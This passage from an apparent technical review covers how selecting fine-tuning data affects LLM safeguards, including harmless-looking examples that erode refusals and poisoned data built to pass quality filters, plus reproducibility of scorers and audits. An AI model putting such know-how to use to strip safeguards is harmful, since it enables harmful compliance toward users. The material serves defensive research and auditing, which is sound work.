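The differences in accuracy are within the spread between runs, so a developer who checked only accuracy in mathematics would have no reason to prefer one subset to another. The safety figures are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points for the random subset and 16.0 for the lowest-ranked one, so only the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked subsets is reasonably clear.

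The effect was weaker on the other model families that He and colleagues tried. When they reused the Alpaca examples ranked highest using Llama 2's internal states, the rate was 57.0% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Google's Gemma-7B, it was 49.3%, compared with 34.2%.

### What makes a harmless example risky

The gradient ranking adapts the gradient comparison used in LESS. For an example with gradient g,

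risk score = (g · g_harm) − (g · g_safe)

where g_harm is the average gradient of examples that comply with harmful requests, and g_safe is the average for refusals of the same requests. A high score means that a small training step on the example should make compliance more likely relative to refusal. It is a reason to inspect or remove the example, but it doesn't prove that the example will do damage.

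Such scores can be badly wrong. When He and colleagues used only the first term, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, which should have been the safest, led to a harmful response rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the top 100. The ranking by internal states worked best on Alpaca but was reversed on GSM8K, where the top 100 problems led to a rate of 18.3% and the bottom 100 to 47.3%. The gradient score also describes only the start of training, and the damage depends on settings such as the batch size. Developers therefore need to test a risk score on the data and model they plan to use before relying on it.

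Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or mathematics. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen list examples from Alpaca led to a rate of 39.4%, and on randomly chosen mathematics examples to 56.3%. He et al. suggest that the opening words matter, since safety training mostly affects how a response begins. A model fine-tuned to start its answers with "1." may be less likely to start with a refusal.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on comparing the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after harmless fine-tuning. The activity for harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable, but it shifted towards compliance. Apparently, the fine-tuned model could still recognise a harmful request but was more likely to answer it.

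The studies disagree about which harmless examples look risky. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions, usually with long answers, were the most likely to weaken safeguards. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) flagged arithmetic word problems, direct coding tasks and failed attempts to use software tools. A simple rule such as "leave out the lists" would therefore miss much of the problem and remove examples that many users need.

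Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, argue that the loss of safeguards depends on how closely the training examples resemble one another. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal states to sort Alpaca into 20 clusters of similar examples, then fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions. The harmful response rate was 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the top 100 examples chosen by He and colleagues' approach. On Dolly, a set of instructions and answers written by people, the rates were 68.7% and 52.3%. An automated classifier judged these responses, so the figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. In their explanation, the model fits a narrow set of examples too closely and loses some of its earlier training.

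The experiment doesn't settle whether similarity or format was responsible, because lists dominated the chosen clusters. If similarity was responsible, selection methods that collect close matches to one target task would be riskier than methods that choose examples from across the pool. Hsiung and colleagues did not test that prediction.

### Choosing the original safety data

The damage also depends on the examples that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung and colleagues safety-trained an untuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses. They compared the full set with subsets chosen for their similarity to the data used in later fine-tuning. That data included Alpaca and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

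| Safety data | Harmful response rate before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,774 examples | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |
| 5,000 least similar to the task | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 most similar to the task | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |

Models trained on the three subsets looked equally safe before fine-tuning, but the one trained on the examples least similar to the fine-tuning data kept its safeguards best. Hsiung and colleagues think a model processes similar data through the same internal pathways, so fine-tuning on similar data overwrites the weights that produce refusals. The largest difference they highlight is 10.33 points, which matches the gap for a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on SAMSum (80.3% against 70.0%).

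Most of the gaps are smaller, partly because two subsets of 5,000 from a set of 7,774 must share at least 2,226 examples. With subsets of 1,000, random safety data did worse than the most similar data after training on Alpaca, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. Using all the safety data protected the 7-billion-parameter model better than any subset.

Hsiung and colleagues also recommend keeping safety data confidential, because an attacker who has it could build a fine-tuning set to resemble it. This would make auditing harder, since outsiders couldn't measure how similar the safety data is to a fine-tuning set.

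*Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, selects safety data without using information about the later fine-tuning task. It learns a weight for each safety example by simulating a small harmful update to the model and giving more weight to the examples that leave it best able to answer safely afterwards. In the main experiment, the researchers selected 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples, trained Llama-2-7B on them, and then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, a mix of mathematics problems and openly harmful data (0% to 30% harmful).

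| Safety data | Average harmful response rate | Safety training time |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,604 examples | 62.1% | 3.03 hours |
| 5,000 random | 65.1% | 1.32 hours |
| 5,000 least similar to the task | 76.7% | 1.36 hours |
| 5,000 chosen by Pharmacist | 61.6% | 1.28 hours |

Pharmacist roughly matched the full set with less than half the training time, but selecting the data took 3.87 hours. Selection and fine-tuning together took 5.46 hours, compared with 3.31 hours for fine-tuning on the full set. Training on the selected examples saves about 1.7 hours per model, so a developer saves time overall from the third model onward. Liu and colleagues have published their subset.

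The safety gain from Pharmacist's selection is modest. With 10% harmful data in the fine-tuning set, the three models answered an average of 60.0% of harmful requests with Pharmacist, 59.0% with the full safety data set and 63.5% with random examples from it. Changing the safety data set made a much bigger difference than carefully choosing half of it. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics alone, a model trained on Pharmacist's BeaverTails subset answered 55.7% of harmful requests, while one trained on its selection from another set, RepNoise-Refusal, answered 2.2%.

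The poor result for the least similar examples came from Hsiung and colleagues' own selection rule, so it conflicts with their finding. On RepNoise-Refusal, the same rule did about as well as random selection. Liu and colleagues conclude that dissimilarity alone is not enough in a complex data set. The quality of the answers may also have mattered, because Hsiung and colleagues took their answers from a model with strong safeguards. Developers can't yet assume that the least similar safety data are the best.

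### Filtering the fine-tuning data for safety

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can't change its original safety training but can choose what to train it on next. SEAL, a method by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learns a weight w for each fine-tuning example by solving one optimisation problem inside another:

choose w to minimise L_safe(θ*), where θ* minimises the sum of w × L over the fine-tuning examples

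Here L is the loss on a fine-tuning example, θ* is the model trained on the weighted data, and L_safe is that model's loss on a separate set of safe answers. Examples that conflict with the safe answers get lower weights, and the developer trains on the examples with the highest weights.

Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on about 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. SEAL kept 80% of the data. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data. Averaged over three test sets, SEAL's win rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher than random selection's for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.7 points higher for Merlinite-7B. The researchers also measured running times for Merlinite on four GPUs, using a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, to select the data.

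| Fine-tuning data | Selection | Fine-tuning | Safety gain (points) | Task gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | None | 16 hours | – | – |
| Random 80% | None | 13 hours | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SEAL 80% | 14 hours | 13 hours | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| Random 20% | None | 3 hours | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| SEAL 20% | 14 hours | 3 hours | 14.5 | 4.7 |

SEAL clearly improved safety when it kept 80% of the data, which let it discard most of the unsafe fifth and keep nearly everything else. At 20%, a random subset was just as safe, probably because the model saw far less unsafe data, and took 14 fewer hours than SEAL. SEAL's advantage at that size was better performance on the task. The developer can reuse the selection for later models, but a single run with SEAL took longer than fine-tuning on the full dataset.

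The gain nearly disappeared when the data were already harmless. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, SEAL raised the average win rate by 1.5 points over standard fine-tuning, while random selection raised it by 0.8 points and did slightly better than SEAL on the test made up entirely of harmful requests. Selecting whole examples may be too coarse for such data. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) selects individual tokens, so it can keep the useful part of an example and drop the part that would weaken safeguards. Its method beat SEAL on both safety and the target task when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on harmless data.

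Newer gradient methods have made filtering much cheaper. Reddy and colleagues published one in October 2026 that computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compresses them heavily. It processed all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 mixture in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, which would cost roughly $80 at an assumed $10 per GPU-hour. The team removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses and released the rest as SafeTulu.

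The safeguards were tested with an automated attack that adds text to a harmful request until the model complies. Training on SafeTulu instead of the full mixture cut the attack's success rate by up to 22% across Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. This worked better than filtering with a language model as judge or with the method of He and colleagues, and the models largely kept their abilities in mathematics, coding and medicine. These results are more relevant to ordinary developers than SEAL's main test, because Tülu 3 is widely used and had no block of unsafe examples added to it.

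But how well gradients identify risky data varies by model. In a separate test, Reddy and colleagues used models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code. They checked whether the gradients of the insecure examples resembled those of the harmful answers more than the gradients of matching secure code did. For a randomly chosen pair of insecure and secure examples, the insecure one was more similar to the harmful answers 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model, but only 60.4% with a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%.

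Developers can also mix a few safety examples into the fine-tuning data, which requires no scoring. Hsiung and colleagues tested one version of this, SafeInstr, on the 7-billion-parameter model trained with all their safety data. Adding safety examples equal to 3% of the fine-tuning set cut the harmful response rate from 32.3% to 21.7% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and from 29.7% to 2.7% after fine-tuning on SAMSum, with no loss in summary quality. SafeInstr also works alongside data selection. In Shen and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding it to SEAL raised the win rate on harmful requests from 69.3% to 77.3%.

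### What quality filters remove and keep

Most developers who select data use a general quality scorer, which has no safety data to refer to. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues measured how much protection such a scorer gives. They mixed 100 test examples into 1,900 ordinary Dolly examples, rated them all with an open quality scorer called DataMan, and removed the lowest-rated ones. The test examples were openly harmful in one version, while in another they looked harmless but had been ranked as risky for Llama 2 by He and colleagues' method.

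| Share of the data removed | Openly harmful examples left | Harmless-looking risky examples left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| 30% | 6 | 88 |
| 50% | 6 | 88 |
| 70% | 6 | 88 |
| 90% | 0 | 32 |

The filter was good at removing openly harmful text, which tends to get low ratings, but it kept risky examples that looked harmless more often than it kept ordinary ones. When it removed 70% of the data, 88 of the 600 remaining examples were risky, so their share rose from 5% to about 15%. A content filter wouldn't have solved the problem, because LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful examples but none of the harmless-looking ones.

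Results for openly harmful data varied with the scoring method. With Superfiltering, the share of harmful examples sometimes rose because the filter discarded harmless examples faster. Li and colleagues also found that people can write examples designed to pass a quality filter and still weaken safeguards.

To see how much the remaining data mattered, they fine-tuned models and had GPT-4o-mini rate their responses to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the average ratings for models fine-tuned on ordinary Dolly data, with no test examples added.

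| Model | Before fine-tuning | After unfiltered Dolly | After the top-rated 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.13 | 2.25 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.28 | 2.74 | 1.73 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 1.69 | 2.20 | 1.69 |

Fine-tuning on only the top-rated tenth of the data still left both Llama models less safe than before, while the Qwen model returned to its starting level. Filtering helped all three models, but the comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen tenth, so the improvement may come from training on less data. SEAL's results with a random 20% suggest that using less data could explain much of the improvement.

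The 100 risky examples had less effect when mixed with other data than when used alone. Training Llama 2 on them alone gave an average rating of 3.08. Adding them to unfiltered Dolly raised the rating only from 2.25 to 2.35, and adding them to Dolly after 90% filtering raised it from 1.65 to 1.89. At two of the filtering levels in between, the model trained on the mixture was slightly safer than the one trained on Dolly alone. Most of the damage to the model's safeguards in this experiment therefore came from the ordinary data.

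Li and colleagues explain mathematically why good data can have this effect. Let L_safe be the model's loss on a set of safe answers, with gradient g_safe. If training step t has size η and uses a gradient g from the fine-tuning data, then over the whole run

increase in L_safe ≥ sum of [−η (g_safe · g)] − (β/2) × sum of [η² |g|²]

where β limits how quickly the gradient of the safety loss can change. When the fine-tuning gradients keep pointing away from the safety gradient, the first sum is positive. If it is larger than the second term, the safety loss must rise. This happens whether the training text is excellent or poor, because the text's quality appears nowhere in the formula.

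A quality scorer such as DataMan or ChatGPT rates the text without computing either gradient. It gives an example the same rating whichever model the developer plans to train, although the example's effect on safeguards differs from model to model. A high score is reasonable evidence that an example is well written and some evidence that it isn't openly harmful, but it isn't evidence that a model will still refuse harmful requests after training on it. The developer has to test the fine-tuned model to find that out.

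## Whether a proprietary scorer's selection can be repeated

Nobody can repeat a selection made with a proprietary scorer once the company has retired the snapshot. People can still rerun the selection if the company has changed the service without renaming it, or if the service rates identical requests differently, but the rerun may select different examples.

### Retired models

Companies regularly retire old models, and Anthropic says it does so to free capacity for new ones. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, most of the closed models used in the best-known selection papers are no longer available.

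| Closed model | What it did | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Wrote the Alpaca examples | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | Labelled DEITA's 2,000 starting examples | 13 September 2024 |
| Claude 2 | Second scorer for AlpaGasus | 21 July 2025 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Main scorer for AlpaGasus | 23 October 2026 for the last snapshot |
| GPT-4 | Judged the results of AlpaGasus, DEITA and IFD | 23 October 2026 for the last snapshot |
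| GPT-4.1 mini | Judged Han and Huang's results | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | One of two judges in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* | 1 April 2027 |

Nobody outside the companies can now repeat AlpaGasus's original ratings or its comparison with Claude 2. Anyone can still run DEITA's open-weight scorers, but they can't repeat the ChatGPT labelling used to train them. IFD selects data without a closed model, but the GPT-4 judge used in its comparisons is no longer available. From about 16 months after the date in the GPT-5.1 snapshot's name, anyone repeating the GPT-5.1 comparison will have to rely on its second judge, which is open-weight.

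Companies retire models with little notice by academic standards. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and it retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in the model's name. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January, three months later. A paper that takes a year to get from first experiments to publication may describe a scorer that readers can no longer use.

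Retired models may still exist, however. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models interrupts comparative research. It has committed to keeping their weights and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. An auditor with the cooperation of the company that owns the model might therefore be able to repeat a selection that ordinary researchers can't.

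### Changes behind a fixed name

Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail, so the user knows that something has changed. Google sometimes redirects requests for a retired model to a newer one. Since 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. In October, Google did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. An old scoring script may therefore keep running and return plausible ratings from a model that the original researchers never used.

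Google announced these changes, but its plans can change quickly. On 18 September it said it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice, and less than 11 weeks later it began redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests for a model with a date in its name can also be redirected. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), quotes the company as saying that the March version of a Gemini 2.5 Pro preview now pointed to the May version.

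A model's behaviour can change even if its weights don't. Anthropic warns in its documentation, cited by Zhu and Zhang (2026) in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, that changes to the serving infrastructure can cause "minor differences in observable behavior" while the weights stay the same.

Companies also remove settings that published procedures rely on. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model should always take the most probable one. Researchers often set it to zero to make ratings as repeatable as possible. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the 21 October 2026 version of its interface. One provider that Zhu and Zhang tried rejected a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6. A researcher who moves an old procedure to a newer model may have to change the settings as well as the scorer.

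### Different answers to identical requests

Even at temperature zero, the same model can give different answers to the same request. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds each small addition away and ends with 1.00.

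A company's servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the model's calculations add numbers. A model's probabilities can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. The effect is usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model outputs. Later tokens depend on that one, so the rest of the answer may change too.

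Zhu and Zhang measured this instability while preparing to study whether a language model could predict from part of a solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They preregistered thresholds for the model's reliability before collecting the data. The model missed them, so the study never went ahead.

In one test, Qwen3.7-Plus received part of each of four solutions to a problem and estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers repeated the test on a tenth of the problems and compared the order of the estimates. The median rank correlation was 0.400, below the required 0.90 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). But the estimates changed by a median of only 0.0067, within the permitted 0.03.

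The order changed so much because many of the solutions were practically tied. For about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, and the smallest gap between estimates was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A change in the seventh decimal place could reverse the order of two estimates that close. Zhu and Zhang attribute these ties to their choice of problems, so other tasks may give much more stable rankings.

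The other main test had a model rank ten solutions at once. The researchers sent 100 requests and repeated them, byte for byte, the next day. The model returned the same ranking for 78 of them, below the threshold of 99. Most of the changes were small. The top choice stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order.

The service's rankings for the same requests varied even within a single afternoon, and waiting a day added no measurable variation. Zhu and Zhang first suspected that the service had changed overnight, but when they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days, a median of 80.5% of rankings matched within a day and 80.0% matched between days. Five more days of testing gave nearly the same result.

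They also found it at all four providers they tested.

| Provider | Median share of rankings that matched on the same day |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.9% |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | 85.0% |
| Alibaba (Qwen3.7-Plus) | 77.5% |
| Mistral | 74.0% |

The information providers return with each answer didn't help predict these differences. OpenAI includes a "fingerprint", a code for the system's configuration, which took 19 values in one day of testing. Answers with the same fingerprint matched each other slightly less often than answers with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, although about one in eight of its rankings did. The other two providers returned no fingerprint.

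Running the model on one's own server helped only under some conditions. Zhu and Zhang used an open-weight judge with software designed to make its results independent of batch size. The share of well-formed rankings that did not match rose from 1.28% when the server was otherwise idle to 10.75% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. A busy server can therefore produce as much instability as the commercial services had, but this does not show that batching causes the instability in those services.

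The 78% figure does not estimate how much of a selected subset would stay the same. The models were judging arithmetic solutions, not rating training data. And a ranking of ten counts as changed if any two neighbours swap places, whereas a pipeline that rates each example separately changes its selection only when a rating crosses the cut-off.

The exact wording of the prompt also matters. In an earlier version of the probability test, the model answered A or B, and the researchers swapped which letter meant "correct". The median rank correlation between the two labelings was −0.63, so the swap tended to reverse the ranking. Anyone repeating a selection needs the original prompt, including details that seem arbitrary.

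In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) studied a task closer to data selection, because each model scored one answer at a time. Five models rated answers from a company's chatbot for relevance, accuracy and completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model scored every answer ten times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0.

Lowering the temperature almost eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and reduced it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at a temperature of 0 than at 1. Completeness was the least stable criterion overall. At a temperature of 1, Gemini gave a few answers full marks for accuracy on some runs and zero on others. A training example with ratings like these would pass a filter on some runs and fail it on others.

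Some replies also departed from the required format, so the software that read them recorded wrong or invalid scores. In a selection pipeline, such errors could remove an example for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Switching models can change scores even when each model scores consistently. Most of the models rated one answer as highly relevant and accurate, but Claude scored it very low because the answer described business tools instead of the assistant's own abilities. Replacing a retired scorer with another company's model may therefore change what counts as accurate.

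Lau's study is itself hard to repeat. The company's data are private. By early December 2026, nine months after the study appeared, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been retired and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash went to another model. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were about six weeks from retirement. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was still available with no retirement date announced.

### How much two selections overlap

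Small changes in scores can replace a large part of a selected subset. Suppose a scorer rates a large pool twice, both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, and the developer keeps the top 5% each time. The overlap between the two selected subsets depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Correlation between the two sets of scores | Examples that both subsets contain |
|---|---|
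| 0.80 | About 49% |
| 0.95 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 88% |
| 0 (no relation) | 5% |

About a quarter of the subset changes even when the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.95, which would normally count as excellent. The overlap is lower than the correlation suggests because it depends only on the examples near or above the cut-off, while the correlation covers the whole pool. Most of the pool scores so far below the cut-off that it stays out of both subsets despite the noise.

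If the scores from the two passes have a correlation of 0.95, an example at the cut-off on the first pass has a 40% chance of selection on the second, while an example at the 99th percentile has a 96% chance. The two subsets therefore share nearly all of the highest-scoring examples and differ mainly on borderline ones.

This is why a low overlap need not mean a worse model. If the correlation is r, the average second-pass score of the examples chosen on the first pass is

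average second-pass score = r × 2.06

where 2.06 is the average score of the top 5%, in standard deviations above the pool's average. At a correlation of 0.95, the first subset averages 1.96 on the second set of scores, compared with 2.06 for the subset chosen from those scores. A quarter of the examples have changed, but by the scorer's own standard the two subsets are almost equally good. At 0.80 the first subset averages 1.65, which is a more noticeable difference.

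Even a real difference in scores may not affect the trained model, since random subsets often do as well as selected ones. AlpaGasus kept most of its advantage when Claude 2 replaced ChatGPT as the scorer. But similar benchmark results don't guarantee similar safeguards, so a developer who repeats a selection and gets a different subset should repeat the safety tests on the new model.

Real ratings are often coarser than a normal distribution. On AlpaGasus's scale from 0 to 5, many examples receive the same score, and a half-point change can move an example across the 4.5 threshold. The overlap depends on how many ratings near the threshold change between passes. Developers can measure this by scoring a sample of the pool twice, which need not be expensive. Zhu and Zhang's next-day test of 100 requests cost about 0.30 yuan (four US cents).

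### Stored and averaged scores

Publishing every score with the full candidate pool solves much of the problem, because the scores remain available after the model is retired. For Alpaca, this would mean one extra number for each of 52,002 examples. Readers could then reconstruct the subset exactly, try other thresholds, examine the rejected examples, and compare the stored scores with ratings from another model or from people.

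Stored scores can't show whether the scorer would give the same ratings again, and they don't help anyone who wants to score new data. Readers also have to trust that the scores are genuine. Zhu and Zhang's way of keeping records could make scores easier to audit. They logged each request and response with the time, the model name in the response, and a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text). They keep the raw responses private but publish their hashes, so an auditor who later gets access can check that nobody has edited the responses. The hashes can't prove that the original record was genuine.

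Averaging several ratings of each example makes a selection more stable. If the errors in each pass are independent and two single passes have a correlation of r, the correlation between two averages of k passes is

correlation of averages = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation is 0.80, averaging five passes raises it to 0.95, which increases the overlap in the example from about 49% to 74%. Reaching 0.99 would take 25 passes. The scoring cost rises in proportion to the number of passes, but a developer could save money by scoring everything once and rescoring only the examples near the cut-off.

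The original researchers have to average several scoring passes while the model is available. If single passes correlate at 0.80 with each other and the researchers published a subset based on one pass, averaging even an unlimited number of new passes would raise the correlation with the original scores only to 0.89, and the overlap with the published subset to about 63%, because the noise in the original scores remains. The researchers should also fix the number of passes in advance and keep every result, because otherwise they could stop when the ratings suited them.

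Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging for their rankings of ten solutions. Combining three rankings gave the same overall order in 94% of cases, five gave 98%, and nine gave 99.9%. In the other test, the results failed the 0.90 threshold in all 500 trials, even with up to 500 simulated answers per estimate and 748,000 requests in total. Averaging reduces noise, but it can't put equally good examples in a meaningful order. If many examples are tied at the cut-off, a published rule for breaking ties, such as a random draw with a fixed seed, is cheaper and easier to repeat.

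### Open-weight scorers

A company can't withdraw an open-weight scorer from people who have already downloaded it. They can rerun it years later and use a recorded hash of the weights to prove that it is the same version. Zhu and Zhang's own server shows that users also need to control the software and how many requests a server handles at once. Small numerical differences may remain, but an outsider can investigate them, which is hardly possible with a proprietary scorer.

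Whether an open-weight model rates as well as a closed one depends on the test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 models as judges of pairs of answers. They measured agreement with the reference labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge agrees with the labels 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.6. JudgeBench labels its pairs of answers for objective correctness, while each pair in RewardBench has a preferred answer and a rejected one.

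| Judge | Weights | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.720 | 0.873 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 0.687 | 0.880 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.309 | 0.745 |

The best closed models had a clear lead on JudgeBench but hardly any on RewardBench. Both open-weight models in the table did much better than GPT-4o, which is newer than the closed scorers used by AlpaGasus and DEITA. A developer who relied on a closed model from 2023 or 2024 would probably get better judgements from a current open-weight one, although the benchmarks test choosing between two answers, which is not the same as rating training examples.

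Open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones in general ability, too. For most selection work, a scorer that will remain available seems worth that small lag.

A scorer's ratings can be repeatable but biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, an open-weight model, gave highly consistent verdicts on repeated runs. But when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have chosen each position 50% of the time. A pipeline that used the model to compare examples would reproduce this bias on every run. Developers therefore need to check a scorer's ratings against human judgements or known answers, as well as checking that they are repeatable.

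Management researchers who use proprietary models to label text face the same problem when those models are retired. In tests on nine labelling tasks, there was no detectable difference in performance between the proprietary model and at least one open-weight model on each task. This is encouraging, but such tests can miss small differences, and two models with the same average accuracy may make mistakes on different examples. The best time to choose a substitute is before the original is retired, while researchers can still run both on the same data and measure how often their selections differ.

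### Trained scorers and their ageing

With a small scorer trained on a larger model's ratings, as in DEITA, outsiders can afford to rescore a whole pool. But the examples it rates may change over time while its training stays the same. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well finetuned judges rate answers from newer models.

Researchers trained three open-weight models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, as judges that pick the correct one of two answers to a difficult mathematics problem. They trained one set of judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and another set on answers from stronger models, which solved about 45%. They then tested each judge on answers from both groups.

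Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Outdated training data accounted for at least part of this drop, because judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on them, by as much as 7.6 percentage points. The stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. The gain from newer training data was small when the judges only imitated good verdicts, and larger when they learned from pairs of good and bad ones.

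The updated judges did about as well as the old ones on the weaker models' answers, and sometimes better. Training an old judge further on newer answers also worked, and for two of the three models it nearly matched training a new judge from scratch. Nearly all the judges did worse on problems they had not seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models. A scorer trained on one pool may therefore be less accurate on another pool of the same age.

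These results come from mathematics, where each pair had one correct answer, so they don't show how fast a general quality scorer such as DEITA's goes out of date. But they suggest that developers should keep old versions when they update a scorer. The original version can still repeat an old selection exactly, even if it now rates data poorly, while an updated one may be better for choosing new data. Replacing the old version without saving it creates the same problem as redirecting a company's users to a newer model.

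## What an auditor can reproduce of a fine-tuned model

An auditor who has only a model's weights can measure how the model behaves, but needs the training data to find out why. How much the auditor can reproduce depends on what the developer discloses and how much the results vary when someone repeats the same training.

### Levels of disclosure

Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

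| What the developer discloses | What an auditor can do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Test the model and compare it with the base model | Which data or settings caused a change |
| Selected subset and training settings | Read the data and retrain the model, with or without some of the examples | What the scorer rejected |
| The whole pool with every score | Compare kept and rejected examples, and train on other subsets | Why the scorer gave those scores |
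| The scorer's prompt, snapshot and dates | Read the scorer's instructions and compare ratings from different days | What other instructions would have produced, if the snapshot is gone |
| An open-weight scorer | Rate the pool again, with the same instructions or new ones | How the scorer learned its preferences, unless its own training data are public |

An invented case shows the difference each level makes. A company fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer patients' questions. It uses a proprietary scorer to rate 60,000 conversations from 0 to 5 and trains on the 3,000 rated highest. Users then notice that the model helps people who want to mislead a doctor into prescribing a sedative. The base model usually refused such requests. A hospital hires an auditor to find out what changed.

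The auditor has the weights of both models and sends each model 200 of these requests. The base model refuses 92% of them and the medical model 61%, so the users are right. But the auditor can't tell whether the training examples, the training settings or random variation in a single run caused the drop.

The company then hands over the 3,000 examples and its settings. The auditor trains five new models from the same base, each with a different seed, and they refuse between 60% and 68% of the requests, so an unlucky seed is unlikely to be the cause. The auditor doesn't need the scorer for this. The auditor also reads the subset and finds only two conversations in which the assistant refuses anything. The company may never have collected any others, or the scorer may have rejected them, but the auditor can't tell which from the subset alone.

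With the full pool, an auditor can test why the fine-tuned model refuses less often. The pool contains 1,200 refusals, so a random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 60. The refusals average a score of 2.1, and nothing in the selected subset scored below 4.5. When the auditor swaps 60 of the rejected refusals into the subset and retrains, the refusal rate rises from 65% to 88%. Swapping in 60 other rejected conversations leaves it at 65%, so the missing refusals explain most of the drop in the refusal rate.

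Refusals scored low because the company's prompt asked the scorer to rate how completely each answer gave patients what they wanted. The scoring dates let the auditor check whether ratings shifted partway through, for instance because the provider had redirected requests to another model. If the provider has since retired the snapshot, the auditor can't test whether a better prompt would have kept the refusals. With an open-weight scorer, the auditor could add a line to the prompt that gives credit for appropriate refusals, rate the pool again and count how many refusals reach the subset.

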